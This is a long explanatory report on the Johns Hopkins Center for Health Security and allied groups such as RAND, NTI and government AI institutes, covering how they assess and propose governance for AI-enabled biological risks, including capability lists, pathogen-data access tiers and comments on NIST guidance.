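# The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and other organizations working on AI and biological risk

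## The Center and the organizations it works with

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (the Center) is a research and policy group in the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health in Baltimore. Its staff study epidemics, biological weapons and how governments prepare for both, and since 2023 they have also worked on the biological risks of artificial intelligence. D. A. Henderson, a physician who had run the World Health Organization's smallpox eradication campaign, founded the Center in 1998 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2022). It later moved to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and returned to Johns Hopkins around the start of 2017. Tom Inglesby, an infectious disease physician, has directed it since 2016, according to his Center biography.

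The Center works through research and persuasion and has no legal authority over laboratories or AI companies. The Center's *Our Work* lists policy studies, congressional seminars and tabletop exercises, in which participants rehearse decisions in an invented crisis. In Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise, former senior officials played heads of state facing a smallpox attack. Inglesby edits the peer-reviewed journal *Health Security*, and the Center runs a Capitol Hill forum for congressional staff and federal agencies.

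Jassi Pannu, a physician who joined in 2025, leads the research on AI and biosecurity, including new ways to test biological AI models for safety, according to Biohub's *Jassi Pannu*. Anita Cicero, a lawyer, is the Center's senior strategic advisor and has co-written several of its recent papers on AI and biology. She also chairs two World Health Organization working groups on the oversight of high-risk life science research, according to the Center's *Anita Cicero, JD*.

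The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's web page *AIxBio*, named after the field's shorthand for AI combined with biology, lists thirteen policy documents from November 2023 to October 2025. Nine are comments on a government body's draft, report or request for information. In much of its AI work, the Center was responding to questions officials had already asked, which makes it harder to claim that the Center set the agenda.

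### Two harms and two kinds of AI model

On the same page, the Center names two harms that governance of AI should address "at a minimum". The first is that AI could greatly speed up or simplify the return of dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories and could start pandemics. The second is that AI could help people create new variants of pathogens, or entirely new biological agents, that could also start pandemics. Both definitions include outbreaks among animals and plants, and cover AI tools that become dangerous only in combination with other technology. This minimum would not cover an attack with an agent that does not spread from host to host, such as anthrax.

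These AI models come in two kinds. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a general-purpose model trained mainly on text. A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures, and produces predictions or designs. Many papers use the term "biological design tool" for this second kind. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

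Specialists describe the danger in terms of uplift, which is how much more able a person is to cause biological harm with AI than without it. For example, a chatbot that accurately recites a microbiology textbook gives little uplift to someone who already owns the book.

The usual worry about language models is that they increase the number of people able to cause harm, because a patient and knowledgeable assistant can replace some of the training an amateur lacks. The worry about biological AI models is more that they could make the worst outcome worse, since a skilled scientist might use one to design something nature has not produced. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, say that AI is doing both, making biological weapons easier to develop and increasing the harm they could cause. Their report came out of a tabletop exercise about an engineered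 pandemic that kills 60 million people. The fictional attackers were a well-funded group with trained microbiologists and virologists, so the scenario illustrates the potential for greater harm much better than the danger of amateurs using chatbots. The distinction between the two kinds of model is also unlikely to last. Severance and colleagues expect developers to connect biological models to language models, which would let people use specialist tools that are currently too difficult for them.

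How close these dangers are is partly a matter of judgment. In August 2026, a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus unlike any organism found in nature. That same month, RAND researcher Steph Guerra said that AI had luckily not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

### The Center's counterparts

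NTI | bio is the biosecurity program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. It mostly runs meetings and exercises and writes guidance. "We don't run a lab, and we don't serve as regulators," Jake Jordan, who took over the program in March 2026, said in an interview with NTI. NTI | bio's audience is more international than the Center's. The exercise about the engineered pandemic took place at the 2025 Munich Security Conference. NTI's chief executive, the former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, co-chaired it with the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger. The 14 participants included the deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute. Jordan's team also works on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and runs a forum on AI and biology for developers and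 governments. NTI | bio has no more legal power than the Center, but its diplomatic connections would be hard for a school of public health to match.

RAND is a nonprofit research institute that does much of its work for US government departments, especially on defense. Its August 2026 report, with Guerra as lead author, proposes nine measures against AI-enabled biological attack, from controls on sensitive data to public health preparedness as a deterrent. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argued to a wider public for building layered defenses before such weapons prove effective. RAND is far larger than the Center and can have biologists work with specialists in AI agents and information security. Through its government sponsors, it also has regular access to the departments that might act on its advice.

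The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (the Commission) is a privately funded group, not an official body. It dates from 2014 and is now part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, which describes it as a panel of former high-level policymakers from both parties. Its main product is the *National Blueprint for Biodefense*, whose 2024 edition makes 36 recommendations to Congress, the administration and state governors. The commissioners cannot compel anyone to follow these recommendations, but they have personal standing with people who now hold the sort of jobs they once held. The Commission is easy to confuse with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created with an official mandate to advise it.

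Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have what outside researchers most need, namely the models before release and the records of how people use them. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases from the previous nine months or so in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that two involved research to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not treat the cases as a sign of imminent attack, and it conceded that intent is hard to establish. No university center could have found the cases, because the search depended on account information and stored usage data. Anthropic also decided how much to publish. Developers address customers and regulators, and they address one another through the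 Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started in 2023. The Forum publishes common practices for safety testing and helps its members share information about threats.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the Department of Commerce. Its staff test models and write technical guidance for companies and federal agencies. They can draw on classified knowledge from elsewhere in government, which the Johns Hopkins Center cannot count on having. CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, and in September 2026 Bettelheim and Owens described its arrangement with companies as voluntary consultations. Inglesby told them that the public needs to know the most powerful models are under review for national security risks.

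Britain's equivalent is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It publishes research, advises ministers and tests advanced models, sometimes before their release. Its access to the models also depends on agreements with the developers. The institute employs a large technical staff to run the tests, whereas the Center is mainly a policy group.

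| Organization | Legal form | Main output | Main audience | What it has that the Center lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Center | Part of a university | Policy research, exercises | US officials, Congress, scientists | n/a |
| NTI's biosecurity program | Program of a nonprofit | Meetings, guidance | Governments and industry worldwide | Diplomatic connections |
| RAND | Nonprofit research institute | Technical and policy reports | US government departments | Size, government sponsors |
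| The Commission | Privately funded panel | Recommendations | Congress, White House, governors | Former officials' standing |
| Frontier AI developers | Companies, with a joint nonprofit | Models, tests, safeguards | Customers, regulators | Unreleased models, usage data |
| CAISI | US government body | Model tests, guidance | Companies, federal agencies | Official status, classified knowledge |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government body | Model tests, research | Ministers, companies | Official status, large testing staff |

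### Shared money and shared people

These organizations are more closely connected than the table suggests. The Center's largest known source of philanthropic money is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its three largest awards to the Center, each over three years, were $16 million in January 2017, $20.2 million in September 2019 and $10 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains the first of these at length. Open Philanthropy also gave $3.9 million for the Center's doctoral program and two smaller grants, the second in 2024, for early-career scholars. These six grants come to about $50.6 million. The true total is somewhat higher, since the grant pages also mention support in October 2016 and February 2020. A copy of the funder's biosecurity page on Longterm Wiki gives a total of more than $260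 million across all recipients, so the Center has received close to a fifth.

According to the 2017 grant page, Open Philanthropy expected its grant of $16 million over three years to raise the Center's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. The grant averaged $5.3 million a year, so Open Philanthropy was to supply roughly two-thirds of the new budget. The budget did not rise by the full amount because part of the grant replaced money from UPMC, and part let staff give up projects they thought less important. The two-thirds figure is a 2017 projection, and the share today may be quite different.

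Open Philanthropy argued that the grant would make the Center more independent. It said that government grants and contracts had limited what the Center could work on, and that mostly unrestricted money would let its staff give more candid advice. This is plausible, since an organization that depends on federal contracts has reason to be careful about criticizing federal agencies. But the grant also made the Center dependent on Open Philanthropy. On the same page, Open Philanthropy describes the Center as open to "ongoing input" from the funder and says the Center had given global catastrophic risks a lower priority than the funder did. Under the grant, the Center planned to spend about a third of its funding and staff time on these risks.

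So the grants probably did shift the Center's attention toward the worst possible outbreaks, and the two harms it now puts first in AI governance fit that emphasis. But the interest predated the grants, since Inglesby co-wrote a paper on pathogens with pandemic potential in 2015. The grant pages also don't show the funder choosing any particular policy recommendation.

Open Philanthropy has also funded NTI | bio. Severance and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy and write that their exercise and report would have been impossible without it. Jaime Yassif was the Open Philanthropy program officer whose favorable opinion of the Center informed the 2017 grant. Yassif then joined NTI | bio as a senior fellow to carry out projects under a $1.9 million Open Philanthropy grant, which NTI announced at the same time, and later led the program until the end of 2025. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who investigated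 Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to the Center, is an alumnus of the Center's fellowship for emerging leaders in biosecurity, according to The Org's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. The 2019 grant helped pay for the fellowship.

Pannu went through the same fellowship in 2022. According to IFP's *Jassi Pannu*, she had previously consulted for the Commission and helped draft its *Apollo Program for Biodefense*, a plan for federal investment. She had also worked on diagnostics at Google. An April 2025 event transcript from Brookings (2025) lists Gerald Epstein as an adjunct senior scientist at RAND, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Our People* also includes Epstein, who took part in NTI's Munich exercise. The transcript lists Aurelia Attal-Juncqua as a RAND policy researcher, and *Our People* lists her as a member of the Center's staff.

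These connections make agreement among the organizations weaker evidence than it first appears. If the Center, NTI | bio and RAND all favor some control on biological data, they may not have reached that view independently. The connections don't show that anyone's advice is wrong or bought. Some overlap is to be expected in a small field, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy found little independent policy research on biosecurity of any kind.

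### How to judge influence

The overlap also makes it hard to say whose idea a policy was. Publication dates can show whether the Center was the first to propose a measure publicly. Sometimes they will show that it was not, because many of its AI documents reply to official requests.

Another question is whether an official text, such as a statute or an agency's guidance, adopted the measure, and if so, whether in the form the Center wanted or a weaker one. If the text cites the Center, the drafters knew its work, but they might have made the same decision without it. A missing citation proves even less, because Pannu and her colleagues regularly brief officials, and official texts seldom cite briefings.

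Many others have asked for rules similar to the Center's, and such overlap often makes a claim of influence harder to support. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), covers general-purpose AI models, biological data, biological AI tools and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which is most of the Center's agenda on AI and biology. Beth Cameron, one of the contributors, had taken part in NTI's Munich exercise the year before. The Center's share of the credit depends heavily on whether its proposal came early, or whether the official wording follows its own.

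## Defining dangerous capabilities and data: work with RAND

In June 2024 the US and British governments were both working on tests of AI models for biological dangers, but neither had published a standard method, and the companies had no common method. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), a preprint most of whose authors worked at the Center, reviewed what twelve developers had made public by March 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had described their biological testing in detail, and six of the others had published nothing. The preprint proposed a list of capabilities that everyone should test for first. It calls these "capabilities of concern", meaning things an AI model can do in biology that could contribute to very large harm and so warrant testing and safeguards.

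### From laboratory rules to AI capabilities

The list came from existing US laboratory policy on dual-use research, which is legitimate research that could be misused to cause serious harm. The policy identifies seven effects that make an experiment worrying, including making a pathogen more harmful, helping it escape immunity or treatment, and recreating one that no longer exists in nature. For each effect, Pannu and colleagues named AI abilities that could produce it on a computer or help someone produce it in a laboratory. For immune escape, for example, they listed the ability to generate virus variants that existing vaccines would not stop. For recreating extinct pathogens, they listed step-by-step help with laboratory work, which sounds more like something a language model would do than a biological model.

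The reasoning was that biological AI models do on a computer what scientists otherwise do slowly, by trial and error. If so, decades of argument about which experiments are too dangerous should apply to the models as well. This is a sensible place to start, but Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that rules for single experiments give little guidance on what happens when someone connects a chatbot, a design model and an automated laboratory.

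They also rejected the more familiar approach of listing dangerous pathogens. A list is easy to follow, because a virus is either on it or not. But it can't cover an organism that nobody has made yet, and it may leave officials feeling safer than they are. A National Academies panel had made much the same argument in 2006.

In November 2024 three Center staff and two RAND researchers published *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* in *Nature* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). They described tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers were asking OpenAI's GPT-4o for help with standard tasks such as keeping cells alive in culture. They urged governments to decide faster which risks matter most and what counts as adequate testing. Pannu and RAND staff also wrote the proceedings of an expert meeting on hazardous capabilities, which RAND published in 2025.

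Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of the list in May 2025 as *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They had narrowed the subject to biological AI models and ranked the capabilities by priority. The top priority was capabilities that could help someone give a pathogen pandemic potential, since the harm from a toxin or a germ that doesn't spread is self-limiting. The ranking also drew on a US policy of May 2024, which had put research on potential pandemic pathogens in its highest-priority category. According to the 2025 paper, scientists had by then fully achieved and validated only one of the listed examples, the generation of virus variants that evade immunity.

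The Center had tied its list to categories in the 2024 policy, but in the same month an executive order superseded that policy and called for a revised one. The White House had not published the revision by August 2026, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues.

### What RAND measured

RAND had meanwhile tried to measure uplift directly. In its exercise (RAND, 2024), researchers played members of non-state groups and planned biological attacks in realistic scenarios. According to a summary by AI CERTs, there were four scenarios, and teams of three had up to 80 hours to write a plan. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Judges scored each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale. RAND concluded that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack.

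The Center's researchers thought this showed little about later models. In the June 2024 preprint, they pointed to a similar OpenAI study in which experts using GPT-4 did better on all five measures of planning, though not by a statistically significant margin. That was weak evidence on its own, and their argument depended mostly on expecting models to keep improving. Cicero made a similar argument in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), saying that people should listen to AI developers about what the next generation of models might do. In the same article, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, objected to the impression that AI had made biological weapons easy to produce.

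Late in 2024, other critics went further, arguing that the available evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. They wanted researchers to examine every step in making a weapon, including obtaining materials, specialized skills and laboratory facilities.

A year later RAND published a paper with a contrary conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. McKelvey was one of the two RAND researchers who had co-written the *Nature* commentary. Brent and McKelvey disputed the belief that making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire in the lab and find hard to write down. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. They also recorded dialogues in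 which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person toward a weapon.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A novice with accurate instructions may still fail to carry them out, and the Norwegian made an explosive, not a virus. The findings of the two RAND publications could also both be true, because they address different questions. The 2024 exercise compared teams with and without a language model, whereas Brent and McKelvey checked whether the models' advice was right.

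In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI agents, meaning language models that can browse, run software and complete tasks, could operate biological AI models for an untrained person. They tested seven leading language models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function. All, even those that refused almost nothing, did worse when the question described a realistic design project.

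The team then had agents operate two tools: EVEscape, which predicts how viruses evade immunity, and another that designs proteins. The agents could run both, though most did so inconsistently, and many failures came from mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. The leading closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, often refused or ran into content filters, especially when a task involved viral proteins, so some of the poor results reflect safeguards rather than a lack of ability. EVEscape comes from the research that Pannu and colleagues cited for the one capability on their list that scientists had already achieved.

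These results weaken the sceptical case. Lee and colleagues also note that leading models now match or beat human experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, a practical skill that goes beyond book knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, has become more worried too. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that frontier AI may substantially lower the barriers to using advanced biological capabilities. Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) reports that in the five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, the users had hidden which country they were in.

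But these findings still don't provide the evidence critics have demanded about the whole chain of steps to a biological attack. None covers a weapon all the way through production and release, and most concern advice or design on a computer. AI now seems to provide real uplift in planning and design, but it is much less clear how much it improves a person's chance of succeeding in a laboratory.

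According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND's August 2026 report proposes nine measures in four classes: managing access to information, cutting off materials, detecting misuse and deterring attackers. The RAND team considered six kinds of attacker, from a poorly resourced individual to a state nearly as advanced as the United States. A lack of information or materials may stop a lone attacker but will seldom stop a state, so the plan relies on deterrence against states. RAND also wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool warning signs that each would dismiss as noise on its own. Several measures would be less effective if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. The report covers only events at least about ten times the scale of COVID-19, a higher threshold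 than the Center uses.

The Center mostly ranks harms and proposes rules, while RAND both proposes rules and runs tests. RAND's researchers have published conflicting judgments of the danger, so any citation of "RAND's view" needs to specify the year and authors.

### Grading pathogen data

The Center and RAND have collaborated most closely on the data used to train biological AI models. Three Center researchers and two from RAND helped write *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for controlling access to biological data. The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

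| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is most of biology | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
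| 4 | What makes variants worse than natural strains, in families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

The levels rise with the danger of the virus family and with how directly the data connect a virus's genes to its behavior. Genetic sequences alone rank low, while functional data, which record what a particular change does to a virus, rank near the top. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that biology is too noisy for a model to work out such effects from sequences alone.

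They have some evidence that training data affect what a model can do. The developers of two well-known biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models performed poorly on tasks involving those viruses. Several of the paper's authors, including Pannu and two Center colleagues, later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

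This experiment doesn't fit the framework well, though, because the added training used plain sequences, which belong on level 1, and still improved a skill that the framework associates with level 3. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough from sequences. The experiment also shows that developers achieve little by leaving data out when anyone can download the same data and train the model on them. When the developers of an earlier genomic model excluded such viruses, other scientists undid the exclusion within weeks, according to the Center's 2024 preprint.

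The proposal would apply only to a narrow category of new data, before they become public, because nobody can recall data that are already online. Bloomfield and colleagues want most data to stay open because open data speed up discovery and because governments should be wary of restricting expression. Good functional data are expensive to produce and require expertise, while computing and coding skills are widely available. If Bloomfield and colleagues are right about functional data, controlling the output of a few laboratories could do more than trying to supervise everyone who trains a model.

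At the top two levels, scientists would use trusted research environments, secure computing systems that hold the data. A researcher sends in code, the code runs next to the data, and only results that pass a check leave the system. Health researchers already study patient records this way, for instance through OpenSAFELY in England. An environment for AI training would need more safeguards, because exporting a trained model can also export what it learned from the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar researchers from exporting models trained on highly hazardous data. Large AI training runs also need far more computing power than the environments used for health research have had to provide, so Congress would have to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could afford.

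Congress would also create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and committees would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal the decision. Privately funded scientists would also have to comply, whereas many earlier US rules applied only to people who took government money.

The draft levels are not yet rules that a scientist could apply. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize dual-use policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same two words to define their own levels. They leave it to the Board to turn the definitions into objective tests, for example by naming virus families. Naming families would bring back some of the list-making that the Center had argued against in its capability papers, but this may be unavoidable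 because a laboratory needs to know in advance whether a rule applies to it.

The proposal reached a larger audience in February 2026, when *Science* published *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). Its twelve authors included Inglesby, Cicero and Pannu, but not the two RAND researchers. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, which overstates their support a little. The researchers, who had gathered for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, endorsed the general idea of data controls before the article, with its five levels, appeared.

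### Open science and the privacy comparison

Many scientists object to withholding pathogen data, arguing that open access to the data saves lives. The review article *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's position that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. The article also reports doubts that withholding such data would limit dangerous capabilities, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

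A blog post from the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), gives a concrete example of the objection. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on January 10, 2020. Vaccine designers at Moderna and BioNTech were working with early data on how the virus enters cells before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that information could have fallen under level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, but in early January nobody could be sure that the new virus was causing one. The post praises the framework and asks for an exception that does not have to wait for a committee. That request seems right, and the published proposal does not yet include such an exception.

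The main reply is an analogy with medical privacy law. Medicine also depends on shared data, but scientists accept that they can't download identifiable patient records anonymously. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to the sensitive pathogen data, but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it". The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already has committees that screen requests for human genetic data.

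The comparison shows that controlled access is workable but burdens researchers. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the NIH committees can take months, that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. Their deadlines and appeals are meant to address these problems. Pathogen controls would impose similar delays, and researchers may be less patient with them because they would guard against something that may never happen, whereas privacy rules protect identifiable people from a familiar harm.

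RAND's advice in 2026 was close to the Center's. Guerra told Owens that the country should build large "biodata factories" to help cure diseases, while using tiered access to give legitimate scientists the data most open to misuse. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (Aveggio, Carter and colleagues, 2026), which Guerra co-wrote, examined secure, tiered data sharing as one way for safety measures to support research. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) collected possible safeguards and arranged them by the steps in creating a biological threat. Allison Berke of RAND co-wrote that paper and was one of the three lead authors of the Biosecurity Data Levels preprint. In January 2026, NTI | bio proposed its own tiers, described in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), for access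 to the AI tools themselves.

Much of this agreement comes from the same people, who share a funder. In the preprint, Pannu and two co-authors disclose support from Open Philanthropy, and the RAND authors disclose its gifts to RAND. The paper says, however, no funder had a role in the research.

NSCEB, the commission that Congress created, emphasized producing data more than protecting it. One of its papers discusses using data and standards to drive innovation in AI and biology. Pannu and colleagues cite it as an example of government investment in generating data, and add that rules for governing data should develop at the same time. Generating and governing data are compatible aims, since AI developers and regulators both need data in standard formats. NSCEB's 2025 report to Congress made recommendations under six headings, including mobilizing private investment and out-innovating strategic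 competitors. Congress had not passed comprehensive legislation on these recommendations by August 2026, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues.

### What governments have adopted

US officials have mostly ordered tests of AI capabilities without specifying in detail what to test for. The October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report biological models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That threshold measured size, unlike the Center's list, and it ended when the president revoked the order in January 2025. A national security memorandum from October 2024 stayed in force after the revocation. It directs government scientists to test whether AI models could promote the development of biological and chemical weapons. The memorandum came four months after the Center's preprint, but it mainly extended the 2023 order to the national security agencies,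 so the idea is unlikely to have come from the preprint.

Later U.S. documents have done less to address biological risks. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends evaluating frontier models for biological and other risks, but it is not binding. The White House's March 2026 proposal for AI legislation contained no biological safeguards, and the June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review of advanced models only for cybersecurity risks. In Europe, the AI Act exempts models used only for scientific research, as Pannu and colleagues point out, and that exemption could cover many biological models.

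The dual-use policy of May 2024 is the official text closest to the Center's list, and the Center borrowed from it. The Center may also have influenced the policy. Pannu, Cicero and Inglesby helped write a 2022 article in *Science* that called for stronger oversight of risky pathogen research, but others had called for this too. The policy is no longer in force.

Congress has not created the Pathogen Data Board. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe four bills on AI and biological risk. Two would require federal agencies to assess the danger, one would require a national strategy, and the fourth mainly concerns DNA synthesis screening. None would control access to pathogen data. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could write interim rules if Congress does not act. For now, individual developers decide how to handle pathogen data, and some were leaving viral data out of their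 models before the Center and its co-authors published the levels.

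## Testing AI models: developers and government institutes

Frontier AI developers do most of the testing for dangerous capabilities, on their own models, while CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test some models by agreement. The Center advises officials on what the tests should cover and has argued that some of this work needs legal authority.

In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) told a House of Representatives subcommittee on December 17, 2025, that frontier developers measure how much uplift their models give, and that their latest models refuse questions about designing a biological weapon, getting the materials, checking that it works or releasing it. Pannu also said that companies can send their test results to CAISI, but that no federal law requires them to.

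In late 2024 the US and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The models did better on tasks involving DNA and protein sequences when they could also run code and biology software, so a developer that tests a chatbot without such tools may underestimate its abilities. The finding appears in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers on which the Center commented twice. The British institute also makes Inspect, software for testing language models, and the Center has suggested extending it to biological models.

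RAND and NTI | bio held a workshop on AI safety institutes in Paris in February 2025. In its list of work on AI and biology, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security does not mention taking part in the workshop, doing any testing for a developer, or receiving money from one, though a list of publications might well leave out testing and funding. There is no documented case of a developer paying the Center or hiring it to test a model. The Center has evidently talked to developers, since it wrote in September 2024 that they were among those who shared its view of one especially worrying capability.

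### Help for amateurs or a worse pandemic

Developers mostly ask whether a model significantly helps non-experts. The 2023 executive order on AI used a similar test, and its first example of a dangerous general-purpose model was one that made it much easier for non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction. The Center prioritizes pandemic risks, regardless of who the user is or whether they intend harm.

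The two approaches can rank the same models differently. A chatbot that helped an amateur make a toxin would cross the developers' threshold, but the Center would rank it below anything that could start a pandemic. The Center would worry most about a specialist model that helped an expert make a virus more transmissible, even if no amateur could use it.

AI agents are making this difference less important, because an amateur who can get an agent to run a specialist model is a problem under either approach. In December 2024 the Center cited a Microsoft study in which GPT-4 gave step-by-step instructions for using a protein design program, and it urged tests of how much language models help people use biological models. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on agents and biological tools addresses the same combination. The Center raised the issue earlier, but developers could hardly have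 missed it, since they were building the agents.

### What the Center asked NIST to change

The US institute wrote its guide, NIST AI 800-1, for its parent agency in the Commerce Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The voluntary guidance covers "dual-use foundation models", a term from the 2023 executive order for large, broadly trained models that could seriously threaten public safety. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) responded to the first draft with four main requests. Four months later the institute published a second draft, which can be compared with the first.

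| The Center's request, September 2024 | The second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Count the largest biological AI models as dual-use foundation models | Leaves out smaller specialist models, while noting that people could misuse them |
| Add a section on those models, or mark which advice applies to them | Adds an appendix on chemical and biological misuse of general-purpose models |
| Put pandemic-level risks first | Gives extra attention to agents that spread, without telling developers to test for them first |
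| Cover accidents, or state in the title and text that the guide is only about deliberate misuse | Still excludes accidents, but the appendix suggests that organizations may consider them |

NIST turned down the first request, which mattered most to the Center. The Center had checked ESM3, the protein model whose developers had left out some viral data, against each clause of the executive order's definition. The largest version has 98 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and it learned from 2.78 billion proteins, so it easily met the requirements for size and breadth.

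The definition also required high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, and the Center had much less evidence that the models met this requirement. It argued that the developers must have seen some danger, because they had removed viral data from the version they released openly. But that version was well below the size in the definition, and removing the data shows that the developers were worried, not that the model could do anything dangerous. The Center conceded that nobody had published a study of whether such models increase the risk of misuse. NIST's caution was reasonable on that evidence, although leaving the models out of the guide also gave their developers less reason to produce evidence.

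The second draft did more to meet another, less prominent request. The Center feared that developers might feel pressure to confirm a worrying test result by making something dangerous in a laboratory, and it wanted them to use safe proxies instead, such as a harmless organism that poses similar technical problems. The draft recommends safe proxies and tells organizations to follow the rules on dual-use research.

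Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) welcomed the new appendix on the Center's behalf that March in *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They asked NIST to discourage tests with dangerous, transmissible agents outright. In the draft, NIST had noted only that organizations "typically find it valuable" to use proxies. They also asked for studies of whether safeguards work. In an uplift trial, for example, different groups could use the same model with different levels of protection.

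Hanke and colleagues repeated the request to cover biological AI models. By then the president had revoked the order that supplied the definition, so the Center's closest legal argument was much weaker. They also complained that the draft barely mentioned language models helping people use biological ones. This was a little unfair, because the abilities to measure, listed in a table at the end of the appendix, include both coaching a person to use such tools and operating them directly.

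The evidence for crediting the Center with the appendix is weak. The appendix does advise developers to build on dual-use research policy, as the Center had done in its list of capabilities of concern. But its notes cite the policy itself, RAND, NTI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and not the Center's preprint, which the Center had asked NIST to cite in a footnote. The October 2024 national security memorandum had also ordered the institute to write guidance on testing and managing these risks, so the institute had another reason to add detail on biology.

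Other groups made similar comments. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomed changes that matched its earlier feedback. EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025), from a consortium of engineering biologists, asked the institute to look more closely at specialist chemical and biological design tools. The Johns Hopkins Center's comments may have helped with the language on proxies and accidents, but the record doesn't show that they caused either change.

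### Why biological models need different tests

NIST had partly addressed the complaint about biological models by separately asking, in October 2024, for advice on making chemical and biological AI models safe. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied that December in *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024). The Center acknowledged that most such models need no special scrutiny. It proposed looking at those whose developers claim a capability of concern, those trained on highly sensitive data, and those trained with more than 10^23 computing operations, the threshold in the executive order.

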